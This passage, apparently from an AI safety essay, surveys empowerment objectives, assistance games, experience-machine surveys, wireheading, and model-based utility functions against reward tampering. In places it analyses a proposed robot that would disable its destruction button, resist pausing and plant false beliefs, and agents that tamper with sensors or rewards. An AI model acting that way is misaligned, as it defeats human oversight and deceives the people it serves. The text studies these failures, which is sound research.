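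The rates depend partly on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant left the box there. A random assistant would sometimes free the bystander by accident, so doing nothing counted as disempowerment.

At the higher levels of capability, using the empowerment objective instead of an inferred goal reduced the harm. Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight. Of 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander, the combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. Someone also has to decide how much weight each person gets, and Myers and colleagues point out that reversing the sign on a person's empowerment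 would make the same method handicap that person.

### Counting the goals people can reach

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a way to combine many people's power into one objective. A follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives most of the formulas from axioms. One axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person to the group does not change the total.

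Instead of mutual information, they count the goals a person can reach. A goal is a set of states, such as all those with an apricot on the plate. For each possible goal g, the robot uses a model of human behaviour to estimate C(g), the probability that the person would reach g if she wanted to, reduced a little for each step of delay. Her power in bits is then

I = log₂ Σ(g) C(g)²

Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can aim for any of four outcomes but achieves the chosen one only half the time has log₂ (4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

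The power of a whole group is

P = −log₂ Σ(h) 2^(−ξ × I(h))

where I(h) is the power of person h and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours the people with the least. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so P is 0. If the robot takes away the first person's last choice, her own term rises to 1, and P falls below 0 however much power the second person gains.

This protection weakens as the number of other people grows. With two others, raising both from 1 bit to anything above 2 bits outweighs the first person's loss. With a million, a gain of less than two millionths of a bit each is enough. To protect one person's last choice against any gain to a million others, ξ would have to be about 20.

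The robot combines people's power at different times in a similar way, so a period of great power doesn't easily make up for one with almost none. It also prefers a predictable future to an uncertain one. The more long-term power an action gives people, the more often the robot chooses it, but it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action, in case the formula leaves out something important about power.

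Assistance games work less well for groups. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) notes that people with different preferences may have a reason to mislead a robot that is trying to learn what they want. Heitzig and Potham's robot doesn't try to learn anyone's preferences, which removes that incentive, although a person might still get more help by appearing less capable than she is.

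Heitzig and Potham work out what their robot would do in some simple cases. Suppose a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of getting what she wants by 1%. If the robot obeys her first order, her value of C is 0.891. Asking her to confirm once, and starting again if her answers don't match, raises C to 0.964. Asking her to confirm a second time lowers it to 0.958, so the robot asks once and then obeys. The robot also has a reason to commit in advance to how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

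Some of the other predictions are less attractive. For most settings, the robot would disable a button that destroys it, because the person would then permanently lose its help. It would usually allow a pause button, but not if its help made too much difference to her power. A more useful robot would therefore have more reason to resist being paused. Heitzig and Potham also expect, without a formal analysis, that their robot would follow social norms and usually divide resources equally, but might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped those people reach their goals.

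The 2025 paper includes one small experiment, in which a locked door separated a person from most of a grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although its reward had no term for keys or doors.

### Options that don't help

A choice among 1,024 plate colours is worth 10 bits, while a choice about whether there is any food on the plate is worth 1. Du and colleagues' robot ignores a door that leads nowhere new, but it would open one that leads somewhere the person would hate. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it and updating the weights as the robot watches her. This compromise with assistance games brings back the risk of inferring the wrong goal.

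People also need help with things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's empowerment might try to stop them. Counting attainable goals helps somewhat, because a robot that blocks a goal reduces the person's chance of reaching it to zero. That is why Heitzig and Potham's robot eventually obeys an irreversible order. But having a child is only one goal among many, and a robot would still score higher by preventing it if that kept enough other goals open.

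The robot doesn't need to know a person's goal, but it still has to understand the person. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour, leading to "wishful thinking". Their calculation of how many options a robot should offer illustrates the risk. The best number is about e^β − 1, where β again measures how reliably a person chooses well. For someone with β = 2, that is about 6 options, and she picks the one she wants 60% of the time. If the robot thinks her β is 4, it offers 54 options and estimates her power at 3.8 bits, but she picks the one she wants only 12% of the time and her actual power is −0.3 bits.

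The options also have to be real. Suppose the robot measures a person's control by how much they can change what its camera sees. Giving the person a remote control for a screen in front of the lens would then count as 1 bit of empowerment, even though the apricots would still be out of reach. Myers and colleagues also warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations could exploit the measure.

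In an assistance game, an assistant may have reasons to interfere with what the person sees, even though the two share exactly the same reward. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds that interfering can convey something only the assistant knows, or reveal the person's preferences through her reaction. If she has another way to communicate her preferences, the assistant doesn't need to test her reactions. The paper also finds that the assistant has an incentive to interfere when she makes irrational decisions.

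Other options last only while the robot keeps working. If it fetches the apricots whenever the person asks, she has full control over the plate until the robot breaks down. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as if it might at some point start acting at random, or even against people. It would then have a reason to leave her a stepladder so that she could reach the apricots herself.

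## What human goal pursuit shows a designer

Designers who build robots to help people, whether by guessing their goals or by keeping their options open, assume that people have goals, though nobody programmed those goals into them. People perceive only part of the world and learn partly from reward signals inside their own brains, yet they seem to care about things they can't currently see. If they really do, they are an example of an agent that learns from observations and rewards but pursues something else.

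Hibbard got the idea for his model-based utility functions by examining his own motives. As he wrote, his dogs were out of sight. He was confident that they were in the kitchen and, because he couldn't hear them, that they were resting. Their happiness is one of the things he wants, and he judged that they were reasonably happy from his mental model of the house. He also considered watching a film that evening. A film shows him things that aren't happening, much as a delusion box would, but he knows it is make-believe, so it changes his model of the story and leaves his model of the world alone. If a dog in the film falls ill, he has no reason to check the kitchen. (The AI safety researcher John Wentworth makes a similar claim about human values in general.)

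This is one man's introspection, and someone who only wanted to feel sure that his dogs were happy could report the same thoughts. To tell the two motives apart, we would have to offer him the feeling without the happy dogs, perhaps as a pill that permanently convinced him they were well. Philosophers have debated this kind of offer for fifty years, and since 2010 researchers have put it to several hundred people.

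### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in a tank, with electrodes on her brain, would feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. In a later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes in full, she plugs in for life and forgets having done so. Other people can plug in too, so she needn't stay out to look after them. The machine is a delusion box for people. Nozick expected most people to refuse it because they want to do things as well as experience doing them.

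Most people refuse the experience machine. In a survey for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) preferred reality. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) used a shorter description, and 71% of participants refused.

But people can refuse the machine for reasons other than a preference for reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who turned down Weijers's machine gave a reason that contradicted the scenario, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to their families, although Nozick asks readers to set those aside.

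A more serious problem is that people answering the question are choosing between the life they have and a strange new one. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in an experience machine, and to decide whether to stay or leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results for three groups, each told something different about their real life outside the machine.

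| What the students heard about their real life | Chose to return to reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

Each group had only 24 students, so one student accounts for about 4 percentage points, but the answers about Monaco are still informative. Half the students chose to stay where they were, even though someone who cares only about pleasant experiences should leave for Monaco, and so should someone who cares about living in the real world.

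De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. Psychologists use the term "status quo bias" for an unreasonable preference for things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) illustrates it with students who received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random for filling in a survey. Only about 10% swapped for the other item, though they could do so at no cost.

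Weijers measured the bias by changing Nozick's question one step at a time. Removing distracting details raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking students what a stranger named Boris should do, instead of what they would do themselves, raised it by another 12. In the last version, Boris had already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, so neither choice would preserve his present life. This added 12 more points and brought the total to 55%. On these figures, attachment to one's present life could account for most of the gap between the first and last versions, though advice to a stranger may differ for other reasons too.

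Some of this attachment may come from caring about particular people rather than from habit. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 Americans about a machine that would simulate improved versions of their favourite people, and 42% said they should accept. Of another 101 people, who read that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own and would be out of contact whatever they chose, 68% said they should accept. About a quarter of the participants, then, seem to have wanted to stay in reality because of the particular people in it. Inside the machine, their company would have seemed better to them, so their refusal is hard to explain as a preference about observations. The same attachment could explain De Brigard's results, because leaving the machine meant losing everyone the students knew.

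Weijers's last version has another flaw. Nearly all of Boris's happiest times had been in the machine, so the choice was between reality and a much more enjoyable life. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made both lives equally happy and asked 81 people recruited online what Boris should do. Of these, 73 chose reality. The form had no box for "it makes no difference", but participants also explained their answers, and only one of the 73 said Boris could just as well flip a coin. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

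Rowland's result shows that most people give some weight to contact with the world, since any weight is enough to break a tie. Weijers's result shows that about half of them would give up that contact for enough pleasure, at least on someone else's behalf. Similarly, when Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes life feel better, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. A pill is more familiar than a tank, and it also lets people keep seeing the world as it is. People may object less to changing how they feel than to changing what they believe.

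These answers come from questionnaires about a machine that doesn't exist. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) points to people who already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But Second Life is closer to Hibbard's film than to Nozick's tank, because its other users are real and visitors know they are in a virtual world.

### Electrodes and drugs

Some animals and people have been able to stimulate their own brains by pressing a button. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a bar. In later experiments, some rats pressed thousands of times an hour. In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy let hungry rats press for food or stimulation for one hour a day, and some chose so much stimulation that they starved. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013)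 calls the delusion box a precise analogy for this in agents that learn from reward, since in both cases an action increases the reward without achieving anything else.

People can behave in much the same way. In now notorious experiments in the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath let a patient stimulate his own brain by pressing a button. The patient pressed it as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session. A 1986 case report describes a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to relieve chronic pain. She used it all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, then later demanded it back.

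The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems, and that stimulation like Heath's may produce intense wanting with little pleasure. Pleasant sensations may therefore not be what these patients wanted. The woman who asked her family to hide the device seems to have had goals that conflicted with her use of it. On this reading, the current strengthened her habit of turning the dial without making her believe that turning it was worthwhile. Her case suggests that having goals about the world is not enough to prevent tampering, since she had such goals and the device still took over her days.

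Hibbard explains that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his world model predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, both of which he values now. This is a good reason not to start, but many addicts could have given the same reason, and it doesn't help much once the drug has changed what someone wants.

Circumstances also matter a great deal. The sociologist Lee Robins found that about a fifth of American soldiers in Vietnam had become addicted to narcotics, but only about 5% of those men became addicted again in their first year at home. In 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues found that even rats that had learned to take heroin or methamphetamine almost always chose to open a door to another rat instead of taking the drug. The starving rats were alone in a box with only two things to press, while most people have other things in their lives that they don't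 want to lose.

### Controlling what you perceive

A more sweeping challenge to Hibbard comes from perceptual control theory, which the engineer William Powers set out in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. Powers argued that living things act to keep their perceptions close to internal reference values, as a thermostat keeps its reading close to a set temperature, and that they never aim at states of the world.

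The theory starts from a feedback loop. Let r be the reference value, p the perception and G the strength of the response. The output is

output = G × (r − p)

Suppose a heater warms a room by this many degrees above an outside temperature of 5, with r = 20 and G = 50. The loop settles where

p = (50 × 20 + 5) ÷ 51 = 19.7

If the outside temperature falls to 0, p falls only to 19.6. The thermostat cancels nearly all of the change without an outside thermometer or a model of the weather.

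People are very good at pursuing a goal despite disturbances. In Powers's experiments, a person used a handle to keep a cursor on a target while a computer applied a disturbance that the person couldn't see. The handle's movements were an almost perfect mirror image of the disturbance. This is hard to explain if behaviour is a response to a stimulus, because the cursor, which was all the person could see, hardly moved.

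If a match held under the thermostat makes it read 10 degrees too high, the reading settles at 1,015 ÷ 51 = 19.9 and the room cools to 9.9. The loop regulates only the reading, which has barely changed. If people worked like this, they would have observation-based objectives, and what Hibbard says about his dogs would be wrong.

But a person who sees the match will blow it out, or at least stop trusting the thermometer. Powers's answer is that perceptions form a hierarchy. Simple ones, such as the brightness of a light, are at the bottom. Principles, such as honesty, are second from the top, just below what Powers called system concepts, such as a person's idea of herself or of her society. Higher levels act by setting the reference values for lower ones. The person at the thermostat controls a high-level perception that the house is warm, which she constructs from the thermometer, the match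 and what she remembers about matches.

At that level, though, "perception" means what the earlier sections called a belief, and a robot with a state-based goal also has to act on its beliefs. So Powers describes how an agent carries out a state-based goal, and his theory doesn't show that such goals are impossible. (Active inference leaves the same choice open.)

The theory doesn't settle which actions someone would take to correct a mismatch. Suppose the person in the cold house could take a pill that would make her believe, falsely and forever, that it was warm. The pill would bring her perception to its reference value as surely as a heater would. If she judges the plan with the beliefs she has now, she predicts a cold house and refuses. Powers allowed for this by letting people imagine perceptions before they act. The tracking experiments can't show whether people want the perception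 or the thing perceived, because the cursor on the screen is both what they see and what they are supposed to move. The experience machine separates the two, so the surveys are better evidence on this point despite their faults.

### How people explore and set goals

People don't spend all their time pursuing targets. In 2023, Franziska Brändle and colleagues studied 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game that starts with four elements and lets players combine them into up to 720 objects. Nothing forces players to prefer one object to another. The researchers found that players tried combinations that were likely to work, but also favoured objects they could expect to combine into many others. They call this a drive for empowerment, although they measured it by counting what an object could lead to rather than by channel capacity.

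The drive vanished when the researchers replaced the objects with ones that had no recognisable meaning. Players had evidently been using what they knew about the world to guess which objects would be useful. A designer who wants a robot to explore like a person would therefore have to give it a good world model first, and then the right bonus.

The study doesn't show that people want control for its own sake. The goal of the game is to discover things, and an object with many combinations helps with that. A player who cared only about her total number of discoveries would behave in much the same way, and the game offers no way to gain options by giving up discoveries.

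The goals that people invent for themselves are more specific. Guy Davidson and colleagues asked people to make up single-player games for a simulated room full of toys, then wrote the games as computer programs that award points. In their 2025 paper, they call goals "reward-producing programs". A typical game might give a point for each ball thrown into a bin from beside the door. The program checks where the ball is, where the player was standing and the order of events, since walking over and dropping the ball in shouldn't count.

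Such a goal depends on a history of states. Scoring only the final state would miss the throw, and scoring the player's view would count a photograph of a full bin as success. The researchers built these references to objects into their programming language, so the study can't show that people's brains represent goals in the same way. It does show that a compact language of objects, places and times can express many of the goals people come up with.

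People can also adopt a goal and start learning from it almost at once. Samuel McDougle and colleagues had volunteers learn by trial and error, with unfamiliar abstract images as the only sign of success. The images substituted for ordinary rewards and produced similar signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. An instruction set the goal and the reward signal followed, whereas in the usual account of reinforcement learning the reward comes first and shapes the goal. Because the goal was to see a particular picture, which is an observation, this flexibility can support the case for either defined goals or maximising observations.

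### What reward does to a learner

Few people devote their lives to getting reward by the quickest route, which seems odd if brains learn from reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people usually misunderstand what reward does. In his example, someone goes for pizza with friends. Her first bite releases reward in her brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see her friends. The reward strengthens the thought "this will activate my reward circuits" only if she was thinking it.

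Turner applies the same reasoning to an AI like the rubbish-collecting robot described earlier, whose trainer rewards it by pressing a button. If the AI later works out that the button changes its habits, it still has no history of acting for the sake of the button. It also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the AI to press buttons, and then nobody would put the rubbish away.

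A standard learning rule shows how much depends on what the learner tries. In its simplest form, with one situation and a few actions, the average push towards an action a is

push = π(a) × [r(a) − r̄]

where π(a) is the probability of choosing the action, r(a) is its reward and r̄ is the average reward at present. Suppose cleaning earns 0.9 and pressing the button earns 1. If the AI presses the button half the time, the push towards the button is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If it does so once in a thousand times, the push is about 0.0001, or 250 times weaker. If it never presses the button, the push is zero, and the higher reward has no effect at all.

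Turner's argument is compatible with the proofs that some learning algorithms end up with the most rewarding behaviour possible, because those proofs assume that the learner keeps trying everything. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would eventually have to travel across the world to take cocaine, if cocaine were rewarding enough. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so designers will avoid building one.

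Another objection is that training selects agents for getting high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an AI gets reward only by reaching a red object, training favours wanting the object as much as wanting the reward. He adds that evolution selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly want other things.

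*Two notions of a goal* clarifies the disagreement by separating target states, which an agent acts to bring about, from success metrics, which a learning process uses to adjust the agent. Turner claims that reward is a success metric and need not become a target. If an AI stops learning when its designers release it, only its targets matter after that. People never stop learning, so learning keeps adjusting them while they pursue their targets, and an electrode can give someone a target they had never wanted before.

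Turner concedes that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. Yet he defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If pleasure is anything like reward (Turner says he doesn't know how closely the two are related), most people meet his definition when it comes to pizza, though they are less likely to meet it when it comes to their children. That fits the surveys, in which people were more willing to take a pleasant pill than to trade their families for copies.

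Turner also compares the reward button to cocaine, and advises keeping it away from a young AI as one would keep the drug away from a baby. This is sensible, but it makes the button's safety depend on the order in which the AI learns things. In a note added in 2023, he limits the essay to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a learned model that the agent uses to plan. People, however, plan at least some of the time. An agent that predicts the reward for each plan and picks the highest will choose the button even if it has never pressed one before, because its choice doesn't depend on first forming a habit.

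### From people to machines

In another essay from 2022, Turner and Quintin Pope argued that AI researchers were neglecting the best evidence they had. People are the only generally intelligent agents we can study, and many of them care about real objects, other people and even animals that can do nothing for them. Some process within a human lifetime must produce those concerns, since genes can't contain a description of anyone's family. Turner and Pope therefore thought it more promising to study that process than to reason about idealised agents such as AIXI.

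This is strong evidence that a learner that receives only sensory input and reward can acquire state-based goals. One clear example is enough to show that this is possible, and the surveys and everyday life supply many. Parents buy life insurance, although they will never observe what it does for their children. The insurance may give them peace of mind, but only because they care what happens after they die. The evidence doesn't rule out competing goals, since the same people also take drugs and watch films.

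It is much less clear that AI training is likely to produce them, and most replies to Turner and Pope concern this step. One reply is that evolution shaped how the brain learns. Our ancestors who found ways to feel fed without eating would have left fewer descendants, so brains may be protected against such tampering in ways that an artificial network would not be.

Bayes's rule shows how much this matters. Compare the hypothesis that reward learners usually come to care about the world with the hypothesis that they usually come to care about reward. Learning that people care about the world multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by

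P(people care about the world | first) ÷ P(people care about the world | second)

The numerator of this fraction can't exceed 1. If evolution would probably have made people care about the world anyway, the denominator might be 0.8, and the odds rise by a factor of 1.25 at most. If evolution had little influence on whether they did, the denominator might be 0.2, roughly Turner's figure, and the odds could rise fivefold.

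Turner argues for a low figure because evolution might not have needed to interfere. A parent who cared only about the warm feeling of raising children would still raise them if there were no easier way to get the feeling. But she might not die for them, and some parents do. People also have obvious ways to get the reward of sex without conceiving, which suggests that evolution didn't protect against tampering very thoroughly. Neither argument gives us a reliable number.

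Another reply is that people have had very few chances to tamper. Nobody could reach the brain's reward circuits directly until the 1950s, so in the learning rule above, π(a) was effectively zero for almost everyone who ever lived. When people found an easy substitute, such as opium, many used it. An AI agent that can edit files on the computer where it runs may be able to tamper with its own reward easily.

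AI training also differs from childhood in when the learner finds out about reward. A child loves her friends years before she hears about dopamine, but a language model reads a vast amount of text about reward and AI before its reinforcement learning starts, so it can have thoughts about reward that the training might strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point and dropped his argument that an AI would learn about reward too late to make it a main goal. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce an agent that mainly seeks reward. Tests on AI models are a better way to settle the question than further comparison with people.

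Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, takes a position between Turner and his critics. He agrees that people had assumed too readily that trained agents would seek reward, but he thinks the possibility should be taken seriously because training reinforces whatever gets high reward. He thinks the question is whether an AI learns to pursue reward before or after it becomes capable enough to make present safety methods obsolete.

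Ngo is more critical of shard theory, which Turner and Pope went on to develop. It holds that a person's values are a collection of "shards", each built by past rewards and active in particular situations. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he calls this "not a theory, or even a hypothesis", because he thinks it mostly restates what many machine-learning researchers already assume, that a neural network is a set of rules of thumb. If so, it is compatible with an AI that cares about rubbish, one that cares about buttons, or one that cares about each in different rooms. Pope defends the general approach by arguing that we don't yet know the mechanism. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles of bird flight also work for aeroplanes that can. This is a good reason to study human learning, but it gives no reason to expect the same outcome from a different learner.

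Even if training reliably produced goals about the world, they might not be the goals the designers intended. As Turner's red object shows, an AI trained to fetch apricots might come to care about orange things on plates, which is a state-based goal but the wrong one. Evolution, if we think of it as a designer, got the same result. People invented contraception because they had goals of their own, and understanding evolution better would not persuade them to give it up.

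Rewards can also be based on the wrong part of the world. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it, and show that even a slight mixture can have severe results. For example, designers who want a household to eat more fruit might reward a robot for keeping the fruit bowl full, but the bowl is full most reliably if nobody eats from it. People make the same mistake when they start saving money for a purpose and end up as misers. Defences against tampering wouldn't help a miser, because he already cares about the money actually in his account and forged statements wouldn't satisfy him.

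Other people also constrain how humans pursue their goals. Most of us are about as strong as our neighbours and depend on them, and someone who pursues a bad goal too hard will face resistance from employers, relatives and the police. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the social norms and institutions that constrain people don't yet constrain AI systems. Some of what looks like good human values may therefore be the result of these outside pressures. A machine that learned its goals exactly as a child does could still behave much worse than an ordinary adult if nobody could stop it.

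## Writing a goal about the world

Instead of relying on training to produce a goal about the world, a designer can write the goal as a formula for the agent to compute and maximise. The formula can't take the state of the world as an input, because the agent has only its actions and observations. Hibbard therefore has the agent first learn a world model from that history, then calculate utility from what the model implies about the state.

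### From history to model to utility

In the first step, the agent compares programs that might describe its world, including programs with an element of chance. It scores each program q by

2^(−length of q) × P(h | q)

where P(h | q) is the probability that q would have produced the observations in the history h, given the agent's actions. It keeps the program with the highest score. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives this sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin gives it 0.125, so the coin program wins if it is one bit shorter. If ones keep arriving twice as often as zeros, the longer program catches up after about 90 observations.

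In the second step, the agent computes

u(h) = Σ(z) P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Each z is one possible sequence of values for the model's latent variables. P(z | h, q) is the probability of that sequence, given the model and everything the agent has done and observed. The designer writes the last factor, u(h, z), which is the utility if that sequence is the true one. For the apricot robot, u(h, z) is 1 when z has an apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise, so u(h) is the probability the robot assigns to an apricot being on the plate.

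The designer has to write u(h, z) before the model exists, so the function must refer to things by description, as in Hibbard's example "1 when John Smith is healthy". Hibbard assumes that the agent can match such descriptions to variables in its model, which is itself a hard problem. The method fails if the designer knows nothing about the agent's world, because the designer then has nothing to describe. Hibbard argues that an observation-based objective has the same limitation, because anyone who can supply a reward that reliably guides an agent must already know a good deal about its world.

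### The hidden lamp

Hibbard works through the method in a tiny world with three on/off variables. Picture them as lamps. The agent's sensors show lamps A and C, but lamp B is behind a panel. At each step, B copies what A was one step earlier, and C copies what B was. A comes on if exactly one of B and C was on one step earlier, except that 1% of the time it does the opposite. Without these unexpected flips, the lamps repeat a cycle of seven steps (1 means on):

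| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp A (visible) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp B (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp C (visible) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At each step the agent makes a guess, and its utility is 1 if the guess matches the lamp it can't see and 0 otherwise. The agent also has a delusion box that can replace its readings of A and C with any values the agent chooses.

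During a training period, the agent has to work out that B exists. The visible lamps look the same at steps 1 and 4, but different patterns follow, so something out of sight must differ between the two steps. If the agent blocks its sensors for a few steps and then looks again, the cycle has usually moved on by the expected number of steps, so the lamps must be separate from the readings. Hibbard used a computer to check 1,458 simple combinations of rules and starting values, and only the true rules produced the cycle.

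Once it knows the rules, an agent with open sensors gets full marks, because B is always what A was a step ago. An agent that blinds itself has to calculate what B should be, and unexpected flips make the calculation go wrong. Each flip affects B at four of every seven later steps, so seven steps without looking let in four independent 1% errors. Two errors cancel out, which means that the guess is right whenever the number of errors is even. With k possible errors, the probability of this is

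(1 + 0.98^k) ÷ 2

| Steps without looking | Errors that could affect B | Expected utility of the next guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.72 |
| 700 | 400 | 0.50 |

After 700 steps without observations, the agent does no better than chance. The delusion box doesn't make up for this loss, because altering what the agent observes of A and C cannot change B. Losing 0.01 from even one step without observations is therefore enough reason for the agent to keep using its sensors. If it lost 0.02 with each observation, however, it would sometimes skip one.

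The argument depends on the flips, because in a deterministic world an agent with an accurate model could calculate B forever without looking. Hibbard points out that such an agent would place no extra value on observing. It still wouldn't gain anything from the delusion box, but any small saving, such as the electricity for a camera, would be a reason to stop observing. This is risky if the model is wrong, because Hibbard's agent treats its most probable program as the truth and so has no reason to check it. An agent that kept a mixture of programs, as AIXI does, would still have some reason to look.

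### Scoring histories

Hibbard's second example shows the contrast with an observation-based objective more directly, because the agent can see the variable that matters. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, and the agent has to predict it one step ahead. Honest predictions are certain to be right three times out of four and have a 50% chance of being right the fourth time, for an average of 0.875. A second agent could instead get its utility when its prediction matches the sensor reading rather than the variable itself.

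| What the prediction has to match | Watches honestly | Uses the box to display its own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reading | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Both objectives are functions of the history, since Hibbard's formula has no other input. An objective that scores only the content of observations must give the same score to any two histories with the same observations. Hibbard's objective can score them differently, because the history also records the agent's actions, and the model can use these to infer which readings came from the box. Hibbard's result therefore doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau, whose arguments cover utilities computed from observations alone.

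In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility for every possible history, including histories that stop, so the agent needs no reward signal. They prove that a best way of acting exists if the utility is continuous, meaning that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its utility to within any chosen margin. Hibbard's agents meet this condition because each step is worth between 0 and 1 and the weights on the steps add up to a finite total.

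Without continuity, there may be no best way to act. Suppose an agent's first press of a button is worth 1 − 1/t if it happens at step t, and later presses are worth nothing. Pressing at step 10 is worth 0.9 and pressing at step 100 is worth 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

The designer must also decide how to value a history that stops. In Wyeth and Hutter's earlier example, the agent preferred a safe reward of 1 to a risky reward of 2 because an ending meant death and no further reward. But a history can also stop in the agent's calculations because one of its hypotheses makes no further predictions. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating this as ignorance and assuming the worst possible continuation. The lowest reward in this world is 1, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step. With the world and rewards unchanged,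 always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, compared with 1 for playing safe, so the agent takes the risk.

This general treatment lets designers choose from many more goals, including bad ones. A utility that counts pictures of apricots is as mathematically acceptable as one that counts apricots.

### The sensor is part of the world

Requiring a utility function over states is not enough, as Everitt and Hutter (2016) show with a simple counterexample in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. They divide the state into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a function d that describes what happens to the reward on its way to the agent. A judge looks at the board and sends u′, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the sensor is working, d leaves this number unchanged. If the agent has tampered with the sensor, d might turn every number into 1.

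Now let the agent's utility be

u(s) = d(u′(s))

This is a function of the state, because the condition of the sensor is part of the state. But the agent gets the full 1 in any state with a suitably broken sensor. If it has a 60% chance of winning an honest game and otherwise loses, playing is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and breaking the sensor is worth 1. The agent knows that it is losing on the board and that its sensor is broken, but the broken sensor satisfies its goal.

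Everitt and Hutter prove that the problem goes away if the utility depends only on the inner state. The function d then drops out of the expected utility, so an agent can't gain by changing it. If the separation is imperfect, the protection weakens gradually. Suppose tampering can change the apricot robot's utility by at most 0.05 when the plate stays the same. Holding up the screen is then worth at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, far below the 0.9 the robot gets from doing the work.

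This theorem covers a single action, after which the agent no longer needs its sensors. It therefore shows only that tampering doesn't benefit the agent, whereas Hibbard's lamp example shows that tampering can leave it worse off. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his utility functions were different in spirit from theirs, but they think a similar argument works for both. Hibbard's second example needs the same care, because the agent's model contains both the sensor reading and the variable it reports, and the safe result depends on matching the goal to the right one.

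People are part of the state too. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) warns that an agent whose goal depends on what people value could achieve it by changing the people. He proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another.

An agent that can edit its own software could also cheat by replacing its utility function with one that always gives 1. Hibbard's 2012 paper proves that an agent won't do this if it judges the change by its current utility function, since a robot that stopped fetching apricots would do badly by that standard. The proof assumes that the rest of the world can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The proof applies to any utility function, so an agent that wants pictures of apricots would protect that goal too.

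### Rewards that no experiment can reveal

Lamp B is out of sight, but the agent can learn about it from the other lamps. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, asks what happens when such evidence is scarce or absent. Many sensible goals concern things the agent doesn't see. In Kosoy's example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa, and she may never observe the result.

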